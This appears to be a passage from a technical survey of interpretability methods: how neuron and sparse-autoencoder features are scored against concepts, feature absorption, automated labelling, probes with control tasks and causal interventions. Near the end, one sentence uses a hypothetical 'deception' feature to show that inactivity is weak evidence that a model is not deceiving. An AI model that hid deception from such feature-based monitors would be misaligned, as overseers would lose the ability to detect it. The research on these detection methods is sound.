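Accuracy is the share of tokens on which activity and label agree, $(TP+TN)/10{,}000$. It is nearly useless for a rare concept, because a component that is never active scores 99.0%. AUROC has a milder form of the same problem. A component that was active on all 100 concept tokens and on 100 others would have an AUROC of 0.995, even though half of its activations would be false positives.

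Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test set. If a researcher tested the component in the example on 100 tokens with the concept and 100 without, they would expect 80 true positives and 0.4 false positives. Precision would be about 0.995 instead of 0.67. A balanced test set can therefore make a component look far more selective than it is on ordinary text.

Some components have both positive and negative activations. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, uses a signed version of AUROC for such neurons. If a neuron's activations on the concept's tokens are mostly negative, its score is 1 − AUROC. The study also scores each neuron against randomly chosen tokens and uses the highest result as a baseline for chance matches.

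### Choosing a score

A component that is active on all pets and nothing else should score highest for the label "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate how scores can fail at this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Precision is 1 for "pet", but also for "animal", because every active picture shows an animal. Recall is 1 for "pet", but also for "dog" and "cat". Only IoU singles out the right label. (Their paper swaps the names precision and recall, because it treats the component's activity as the thing to predict.)

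They turned this idea into two checks and applied them to 18 scores. Both checks started from the correct labels for each component. The first removed a random half of the positive labels, and the second added random positive labels until there were twice as many. A sound score should fall in both checks. They ran the checks on neurons and linear probes in eight settings, covering image and language models, and on simulated components that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of components in every case.

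Only five scores passed, including correlation, F1 and IoU. On the real components, precision never fell when labels were added. When labels were removed, recall fell for only 46% of components, and AUROC, with activations used to predict labels, fell for 53%. Most of the failures came from rare concepts, which matters for SAE features because training pushes them to be active rarely.

Even a good score can mislead if the inputs are poorly chosen. Some studies of language models compute correlation on a sample in which half of the inputs are those that activate the component most strongly. On such samples, correlation fell for only 60% of components when labels were added. Including so many strong activations makes the score behave like precision, because the sample contains few inputs on which the concept is present but the component is inactive.

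Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. F1 and IoU did somewhat worse, probably because a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits every neuron. Correlation is therefore a good default when graded activations are available, and precision and recall are useful additions because they show which kind of error a component makes.

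### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced IoU as a way to match units in image classifiers to concepts. They combined several datasets into one, called Broden, in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They set each unit's threshold so that the unit was active at 0.5% of all image locations. They then enlarged its activation map to the size of the image, marked the regions above the threshold, and computed the IoU of those regions with each concept over the dataset.

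A unit can pass Bau and colleagues' IoU cut-off of 0.04 with only 8% of its active region on the concept, if that region and the concept's region are equal in size. Scores are low partly because the activation threshold is fixed. A unit that is active at 0.5% of locations cannot reach an IoU above 0.1 with a concept that fills 5% of them, even if every active location falls on the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The method is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to establishing that a particular unit represents aeroplanes.

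The most important result from Bau and colleagues compares a layer's units with random directions in the same layer. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained on scenes, and applied a random rotation to their activations. The rotation loses no information, but the number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80%. So the number of matches in this layer depends on using the neurons' own axes rather than an arbitrary set of directions.

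They also showed people the image regions that most activated each unit and asked whether a label described them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method's score was lower there partly because Broden had few suitable labels for simple colours and textures. Räz sees a general weakness here, because the best explanation in a limited set may still be false. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this the argument from a bad lot. Freiesleben notes that even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of the dataset's concepts matched any unit.

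Later methods mostly replaced the hand-made pixel labels with labels from models. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses a model that compares images with text, so researchers can test any concept they can put into words. For language models, researchers commonly have a second model predict a neuron's activations from a proposed description, then correlate the predictions with the real activations. They still use IoU and F1 when they have yes-or-no labels.

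### Neuron identification as a similarity between functions

All of these methods choose the label with the highest score on a limited set of inputs. Yan and colleagues asked how well that label would do on inputs outside the set. Since they treat the component $f$ and the concept $c$ as functions of the input, a score is an estimate of the similarity $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$ between them. Identifying a neuron means finding

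$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c;D),$$

where $C$ is the set of candidate concepts and $D$ the set of inputs. This reverses machine learning, which searches for a network that matches a given concept. Yan and colleagues could therefore borrow its theory of how results on a sample carry over to new data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,\hat c)\ \ge\ \mathrm{sim}(f,c^*)-2r,$$

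where $c^*$ is the best candidate and $r$ bounds the error in estimating any candidate's similarity. The result assumes that $C$ is finite and that the inputs are independent samples from the distribution of interest. For accuracy,

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

with $n$ the number of inputs. For IoU, $n$ is only the number of inputs on which the component is active or the concept present. For AUROC, one multiplies $n$ by $\rho(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the concept's frequency.

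For the 10,000 tokens in the example, with 1,000 candidate concepts that all have the same counts and $\delta=0.05$, the possible shortfall $2r$ is about 0.05 for accuracy, 0.39 for IoU and 0.46 for AUROC. The guarantee for accuracy is the tightest but the least useful, because even a component that never fires comes within 0.01 of perfect accuracy. Reducing the shortfall for IoU to 0.05 would require about 600,000 tokens. The bound covers the worst case, but reliability also differed between metrics in simulations by Yan and colleagues. For a concept present in one input in a thousand, estimates of AUROC and recall were much less reliable than estimates of precision and IoU.

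Yan and colleagues also measure whether the chosen label is stable. They repeatedly resample the original dataset with replacement and label the neuron again on each sample. They then collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until these account for, say, 95 of 100 runs. A second theorem bounds the probability that this set contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true similarity to the neuron exceeds every other candidate's by a fixed margin. The formula also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same data and so share its peculiarities.

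These assumptions exclude some of the hardest cases. If the right concept is missing from the list, the procedure can return the same wrong label very consistently. If two concepts always occur together, as opaque lungs and hospital markings do in the X-ray example, there is no margin between them, and adding more images from the same hospital will not create one.

### Detection, separation and approximation

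A poor score may also mean that no single component could have matched the concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, study when this happens in SAEs. They treat a concept as a set $C$ of points in the space of activation vectors, and an SAE feature as the set $\theta$ of points at which it is active. They distinguish three ways in which the sets can match:

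- Detection: $\theta$ covers $C$, except perhaps for points with a total probability of zero. Recall is 1, but precision can be anything.
- Separation: $\theta$ contains every point of $C$ and no other point in the data. Precision and recall are both 1.
- Approximation: $\theta$ and $C$ differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ over the whole space, including regions that contain no data.

A feature that is always active detects every concept. Separation excludes such features, but it depends only on the inputs in the dataset. A feature might separate bridges from everything else in the dataset and still be active across a large region that contains no data, where unfamiliar inputs could later fall. Approximation penalises this if the error measure gives that region some weight.

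Real features seldom separate a concept perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues define the separation error as the probability of a missed instance plus the probability of a false alarm. In the token example this is $(20+40)/10{,}000=0.006$. Dividing this error by the sum of the two sets' probabilities and subtracting the result from 1 gives the F1 score, $1-0.006/0.022=0.73$, as before.

In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active wherever $w^\top h+b>0$, which is one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single feature can separate $C$ from the rest of the data $X\setminus C$ if and only if

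$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(X\setminus C)}=\varnothing.$$

$\mathrm{Conv}$ stands for the convex hull, the smallest region that contains a set and every line segment between two points in the region. The bar adds the region's boundary. Suppose a model places "cold", "lukewarm" and "hot" at −1, 0 and 1 along one direction. The convex hull of cold and hot includes 0, so no single feature can be active only for lukewarm, but two features can identify it if both must be active.

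The theorem assumes a finite number of concepts, each a closed and bounded set, which together make up all the data. It also lets the feature's weights take any values, so it shows which features could exist, not which ones training will find. It does not apply to top-k SAEs, where a feature's activity also depends on how strong the other features are. In an experiment with artificial clusters in two dimensions, a single ReLU feature separated a cluster at the edge, but for a surrounded cluster the best single feature reached an F1 of only 0.41 at one level of sparsity.

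### From concept to component and back

A researcher may start with a concept and look for the component that fits it best, or start with a component and look for the concept that fits it best, and the two searches can produce different pairings. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pictures of tigers and 300 of cars. Component A is active on all 400 pictures, and component B is active on 20 of the tiger pictures and no others. The table gives their IoU scores.

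| | Tiger | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Component B | 0.20 | 0 |

Component A is the best match for tigers, but its own best match is cars, so calling it "the tiger neuron" would misdescribe most of its activity. The best component for tigers also depends on the score, since B has the highest precision and A has the highest recall. If the list of concepts included "tiger or car", A would match that concept perfectly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that whether a component counts as polysemantic depends on the concepts one tests it against.

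They measured such disagreements on overlapping artificial clusters. For each concept, they selected the feature or group of features with the highest F1, then searched for the concept that best fitted the selection. They call a concept a parent if the region where all the features covering it are active also contains another whole concept. For parents, the second search returned a different concept in 83% of cases with ReLU SAEs and 80% with top-k SAEs. For concepts that lay inside a parent's region and contained no other, the figures were 2.5% and 4.8%. Anyone who claims that a component stands for a concept should therefore report the results of both searches.

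### Components that signal a concept's absence

All the scores above detect activity that accompanies a concept, but a network can also use a component that the concept suppresses. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept, for a given input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and some other source of positive activation. The paper reports a channel in an image classifier that Border Collies excited and Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed.

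The pictures that most excite this channel don't show that Leonbergers suppress it, because they contain no Leonbergers. Scores over a whole dataset may also miss the suppression. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 100 Border Collies among 10,000 pictures, which also include 100 Leonbergers and 100 teapots. Its precision, recall and IoU are 0 for both Leonbergers and teapots, and its correlation with each is −0.01. The ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so the neuron's activation is the same whether a picture suppresses it or merely fails to excite it.

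Hesse and colleagues looked for the inputs that make a neuron's value lowest before the ReLU, and tested their effect by intervention. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier's output, they took the 100 images with the highest activations and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In the classifier VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random patch. It fell to 0.94 with patches that had produced the lowest values for that channel or neuron. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Random patches reduced the activation much less, so the damage done by pasting explains only a little of the drop.

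An earlier method searched for neuron descriptions containing "not", such as "water and not river", by maximising intersection over union (IoU). When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that followed "not", VGG19's activations were almost the same as when they pasted in random patches (2.51 against 2.53). A neuron may be inactive wherever a concept occurs without the concept suppressing it.

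Overlooking these components can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin lesion classifier on images in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, appeared with a coloured patch. A standard correction penalised the model for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The model still treated the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy, and recognised only 17% of malignant lesions shown with a patch. Penalising the model for using either the patch or its absence as evidence raised this to 43%.

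## How closely SAE features follow concepts in the input

An SAE may have a million unnamed features, so researchers have automated both the naming and the check on whether each name fits.

### Labels written by language models

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the usual method to Bills and colleagues, who applied it to the neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023. It has four steps:

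1. Run a large body of text through the network and the SAE, and collect passages on which the feature is active, usually including those that activate it most.
2. Show these passages to a language model, with the active tokens highlighted, and ask for a short label, such as "references to the 1980s".
3. Give a language model only the label, and have it predict the feature's activity on new passages.
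4. Score the predictions against the real activations.

For example, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to write labels and to make predictions. For each feature, the model received 40 passages of 32 tokens, four from each of ten ranges of activation strength.

The fourth step has several versions. Simulation scoring correlates the predicted activation on each token with the real one. Bills and colleagues labelled 307,200 neurons, and only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher. Detection takes less compute, and the model only predicts whether a passage activates the feature at all. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

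These scores are a poor measure of recall. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of passages, and a feature is active on half of those and on nothing else. A detection test might use 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. On average, only 0.25 of these 100 passages would contain the concept without activating the feature. A model that applied the label perfectly would therefore average 99.75% accuracy, although the feature's recall is 0.5. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues tested labels for sets of tokens that share a first letter, they computed F1 over the whole test vocabulary, so every missed token lowered the score.

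A low score is also ambiguous, because it can result from a poor label or a poor feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three experts separate the two causes for the 16,384 features of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-9B. Three language models had already labelled each feature. The experts judged 45–51% of the features to be well explained. Another 43–46% were active on passages with no common pattern, which is a failure of the SAE. Only 5–9% had a common pattern that the labels did not describe.

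These percentages are rough because each expert assigned a final category by hand to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest, often wrongly. But "no pattern" was also more common than "missed pattern" in the judgements made by hand, with 61 verdicts against 20. High scores were unreliable too. Among the features that a more careful review found to have no pattern, rules based on scores alone accepted 58% as well explained.

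One of the experts also found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activated a second feature. Both features had accurate labels, and the expert noticed the gap only when comparing them.

### Judging features without labels

Paulo and Belrose (2025), of the research group EleutherAI, test features without using labels in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. A judge sees five short passages and has to find the intruder. Four of the passages activate the feature to a similar degree, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If a judge can reliably find the intruder, the passages that activate the feature have something recognisable in common, whether or not anyone can put it into words.

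Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges for 56 features from SAEs trained on the small language model SmolLM2. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a language model can do most of the judging. Another method needs even less compute. It measures whether activating passages lie close together in the vector space of a small text model, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores.

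In a variant of the task, all five passages activated the feature, but one activated it more weakly or more strongly than the others. If a feature simply marked the presence of one concept, its weak and strong activations would look alike and the judge would do no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak activation among four of the strongest 51% of the time. This is probably not just because some concepts come in degrees. If it were, a strong activation among four weak ones should be just as easy to find, but the model found it only about 13% of the time. Many features therefore seem to follow a concept less closely when they are weakly active.

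People can also recognise what SAE features respond to in images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants about features from six vision transformers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and an artificial image generated to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, while others described the feature in words.

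Earlier studies had asked people which of two new images activated a unit. Colin and colleagues repeated that test with example images that carried almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but for one network they scored 60%, probably because they could rule out the wrong image. When people click on a single image instead, they have no second image to rule out. Median scores for the six models ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. The similarity between descriptions and images, measured with the image–text model CLIP, ranged from 0.253 to 0.274, compared with 0.19 for mismatched pairs.

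All four foundation models, which are pretrained for general use, scored below a model of the same size trained to classify labelled images. Features that were active in small, well-defined regions tended to be easier to understand, although a correlation across six models is weak evidence. Participants' confidence was a poor guide, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score for location.

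The intruder and clicking tasks test what a feature's activations have in common, so they mainly assess precision. A feature that failed to activate on half the instances of its concept could do equally well on both.

### Sensitivity to similar texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for these gaps in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They then had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar passages without showing it a label for the feature. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it.

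Their most detailed test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose automated labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those scored 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the features that looked well understood failed to activate on at least half of the new passages.

To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, Tian and colleagues gave human raters 62 new passages that had failed to activate their features, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts. The raters called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

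Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell with size in all seven types of SAE they tested. These averages overstate the SAEs' sensitivity because they exclude features that were seldom active and features that often stopped activating when the passage was shortened. These exclusions removed 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger.

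Sensitivity can also overstate how well a feature follows a concept, because the new passages imitate the feature's known examples. Suppose a feature that seems to represent harmful requests is active only on requests about weapons. The language model would write more requests about weapons, and the feature could have a sensitivity of 1 while missing every request about fraud. Sensitivity is therefore recall for inputs similar to the known examples, and recall for the concept named in the feature's label may be much lower.

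Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features stay active when a text is paraphrased. They trained top-k SAEs on GPT-2, varying both the number of features and $k$, the number that may be active at once. For features active on 0.5–5% of inputs, which they call rare, average sensitivity depended on $k$:

| Features allowed to be active ($k$) | Sensitivity of rare features | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
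|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Quadrupling the size of the dictionary changed sensitivity by less than 0.02. Features active on at least half of all inputs remained stable.

The cause is the cutoff below the $k$ highest encoder scores. With a larger $k$, the cutoff falls among features with nearly equal scores, and a small change in wording can reverse their order. One feature dropped from rank 128, the last above the cutoff, to rank 155 after a paraphrase of the sentence. Among the activations closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. An extra training term that kept the scores of active features above those of the closest inactive ones raised sensitivity on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555 for GPT-2, but did not help for Gemma-2-9B.

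Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with sensitivity rising slightly as more features were active. This is probably because they started mostly from each feature's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation, and a larger $k$ adds many weak ones. The figures from Huang and colleagues probably also overstate how often a concept is lost, because a paraphrase can remove the wording that a feature follows and because they applied SAEs trained on single tokens to averages over a whole text.

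### Feature absorption

Some gaps in recall are caused by feature absorption, a term introduced by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) in *A is for Absorption*. In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that was active on most tokens beginning with S and had an F1 of 0.81 for that concept. It was inactive on "short", where another feature that responded to variants of that word was active instead.

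The network still had the information that "short" begins with S. The direction of the "short" feature contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and the feature was about five times as active as the general "starts with S" feature usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

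The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. Since "short" always begins with S, its activation vector is $f_1+f_2$. An SAE can reconstruct it with two active features, or with a single feature whose direction is $f_1+f_2$:

| Token | General and "short" features, no absorption | General and "short" features, full absorption |
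|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| "tree" | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Both versions reconstruct every token perfectly. If $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the average sum of the two activations is

$$p_{\text{other S}} + (2-\delta)\,p_{\text{short}},$$

where the two probabilities are the shares of tokens that begin with S but are not "short", and that are "short". If these are 20% and 5%, full absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25, so training favours it. The general feature then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8. The proof assumes that concepts always occur with the same strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary in a small simulation, its feature was sometimes still weakly active alongside the specific one.

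Sparsity can also work against the specific concepts. *HiPACE* (2026) considers an SAE that represents "fruit" with one direction and drops what distinguishes apples from pears. If $k$ kinds of fruit are present and each differs from the shared direction by a residual of size $\alpha$, the cheaper code changes at

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

At this penalty, the error from dropping $k$ residuals, $k\alpha^2$, equals the saving from activating one feature instead of $k$.

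To detect absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each first letter and identified the SAE feature or features that best matched it. They then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these features was active. Such a token counted as absorbed if one feature had a much larger effect on the model's spelling than any other, and that feature's direction had a positive component along the probe's. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified tokens that were absorbed.

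Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in SAEs with fewer features active at once. The measured rates are probably too low, since the test doesn't count cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the general feature is still weakly active.

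SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses a related absorption score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a feature that misses 30% of a concept's instances while other features cover all the missed ones, so the score is 30%. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts. The extended test measures how much of the activation along a probe's direction comes from features other than the main ones, so it also captures partial absorption.

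Absorption is a failure of recall, and the usual method of inspecting a feature, listing its strongest activations, does not reveal it because the list contains only inputs on which the feature was active. "Short" would never appear on the list for "starts with S", however long the list was. To find such missed tokens, a researcher has to start from the concept and check tokens on which the feature was inactive.

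Not every gap is due to absorption. In the sparsest ReLU SAEs that Zhang and colleagues trained, the best features for a letter were active on only 9–70% of its tokens, and no other feature had absorbed the rest.

### Matching several features to a human concept

If a concept's instances are divided among several features, a score for the best single feature understates how well the SAE represents the concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches small groups of features to concepts that people had labelled in images. The concepts were everyday objects and attributes of birds, such as a spotted breast. The SAEs had between 128 and 4,096 features and learned from the outputs of two image models.

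Their method adapts matching pursuit, a procedure that builds up an approximation one piece at a time. The method picks the feature that best fits the labels, sets aside the images that feature covers, and then picks the feature that best fits the remaining images. The search stops when adding another feature would not improve F1 or, in the main tests, after three features. The concept counts as detected if any chosen feature is active.

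Suppose 100 images show red wings. Feature A is active on 60 of them and on 5 images without red wings, for an F1 of 0.73. Feature B is active on 30 of the remaining 40 and on 5 different images without red wings. If either feature being active counts as detecting red wings, the pair has an F1 of 0.90. Combining features this way helps when they cover different instances of a concept. It would not help with "striped belly" if one feature followed stripes and another followed bellies, because both would have to be active.

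Groups of features consistently matched the labels better than single features did. All the SAEs still scored below linear probes trained on the same vectors, so these groups did not capture all the information that the image models' outputs contained about the concepts.

A good match may also come from something that merely accompanies the concept, such as a background that is common behind birds with spotted breasts. Klotz and colleagues tested this by using an image generator to edit one attribute of a picture while keeping the rest the same. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. Their TAPAScore (targeted attribute perturbation alignment score) is

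$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features matched to the added attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the removed attribute. Suppose 100 edits turn a solid breast into a spotted one. If the "spotted" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.35. If the "solid" group switches off in 30 pairs and never on, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30, and the score is 0.65 out of a possible 2. The maximum is 1 for the everyday objects, which the editors only removed. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

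Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. For top-k SAEs on the bird images, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On the everyday objects, TAPAScore fell similarly at large sizes for three of the four types of SAE. The fourth, the Matryoshka SAE, learns nested dictionaries so that general concepts keep their own features. Its TAPAScore kept rising up to 2,048 features but was lower overall than the other types' scores.

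Chance matches alone cannot explain this pattern, because Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each matching score. They recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but their largest dictionary was small compared with those used for language models, so the best size may be different for those models. Because the edits change only the input, they are a stricter test of coactivation but do not establish that the network uses the features.

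### Precision and recall

The balance between precision and recall depends on how many features an SAE allows to be active at once. In the first-letter tests by Chanin and colleagues, SAEs with few active features tended to have high precision and low recall, and SAEs with many had the reverse. None of the SAEs matched the linear probes on F1.

The same trade-off appears even in artificial data designed to suit SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activation vectors by adding directions from a known set of 16,384, so they could compare each SAE feature with the direction it most resembled. No type of SAE recovered the concepts perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 although they reconstructed the vectors poorly, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that features follow concepts.

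On current evidence, SAE features meet the precision half of the coactivation condition better than the recall half, at least when they are strongly active and the SAE is sparse. Judges can usually recognise what a feature's strongest activations have in common, and absorption lowers recall but not precision. This applies only to features that follow a concept at all, and the experts in the study by Kim and colleagues doubted this for more than two in five features. Freiesleben's definition, taken literally, requires only recall, which is the half that SAE features meet less well. If a "deception" feature had passed these tests, strong activation would be some evidence of deception in the input, but inactivity would be much weaker evidence that there was none.

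## Testing whether the network uses a component

A component can be active whenever a concept is present and still have no effect on the output. To test Freiesleben's functional-role condition, a researcher therefore has to change the component and measure how the output changes. Many studies first check whether the component carries information about the concept.

### Probes and control tasks

The usual tool for this check is a probe that predicts the concept's label $Z$ from an activation $h$. Harding justifies its use with mutual information. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss $L$ on new inputs can't be lower than the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once one knows $h$, so

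$$I(Z;h)\ \ge\ H(Z)-L.$$

In the earlier addition example, where $H(Z)$ was about 0.08 bits, a probe with a loss of 0.02 bits would show that the activation carries at least 0.06 bits about addition.

A probe's success at predicting whether the input requires addition is weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses this concept, because the input text already contains all the information needed. A powerful probe could predict the concept from activations that only record which words are present. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of the language model ELMo. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags.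 A probe can learn random tags only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

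The probe with 1,000 hidden units could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher there (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because it can identify each word more easily from that layer.

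That explanation points to a weakness in the method, because control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Each word's identity determines its random tag, and activations can make that identity easy to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after testing a probe that scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on parts of speech. By that measure, the probe was the least selective in the comparison, but another test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

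A control is most useful when it tests for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a given activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B.

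### Readable information that the network does not need

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is available, not that the network uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied this difference in small transformers that complete strings of brackets such as "([{}])". To choose the right closing bracket, a network must find the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Probes could read two other quantities from the residual stream: the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets in the string's tree structure.

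On the harder versions of the task, removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy. Removing a few directions that encoded distance had almost no effect, although removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy substantially. When Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967, whereas blocking a random attention link lowered it by 0.014.

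The networks therefore didn't need the depth and distance directions in the residual stream, but they may still have used them. Other interventions on the vectors from which the networks compute attention suggested that these directions help determine where attention goes. The networks also had only two layers, each with one attention head.

Larger models show similar gaps. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 74% of the trials the model got wrong. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on Qwen3 14B could often identify a word's category, but that changing the corresponding directions had little effect on the model's predictions.

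Networks can also use components on which probes perform poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions affected the predicted count, even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing the activations there had no effect. A researcher who uses probes to decide which components to test may therefore miss some that the network uses.

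### Removing the information about one property

Harding's test for use begins with a probe but ends with an intervention. Suppose BERT completes "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" instead of "wave", and a researcher thinks it does so by using the information that "man" is singular. Harding's procedure has four steps:

1. Train several successful probes for the property $Z$, here the number of each noun. They should be of a kind that the network's later layers could plausibly imitate.
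2. Change the activation with an intervention $a$ that makes every one of these probes less certain: $H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h))$, where $g_Z(h)$ is a probe's predicted distribution over labels.
3. Check that probes for every other property $Y$ give nearly the same predictions as before: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))) \approx 0$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two distributions differ.
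4. See whether the network now does worse at the task. If it does, it was using the information about $Z$.

The third step prevents false positives. If the intervention also scrambled information about which noun is the subject, BERT might lose its preference for "waves" even if it never used the nouns' number.

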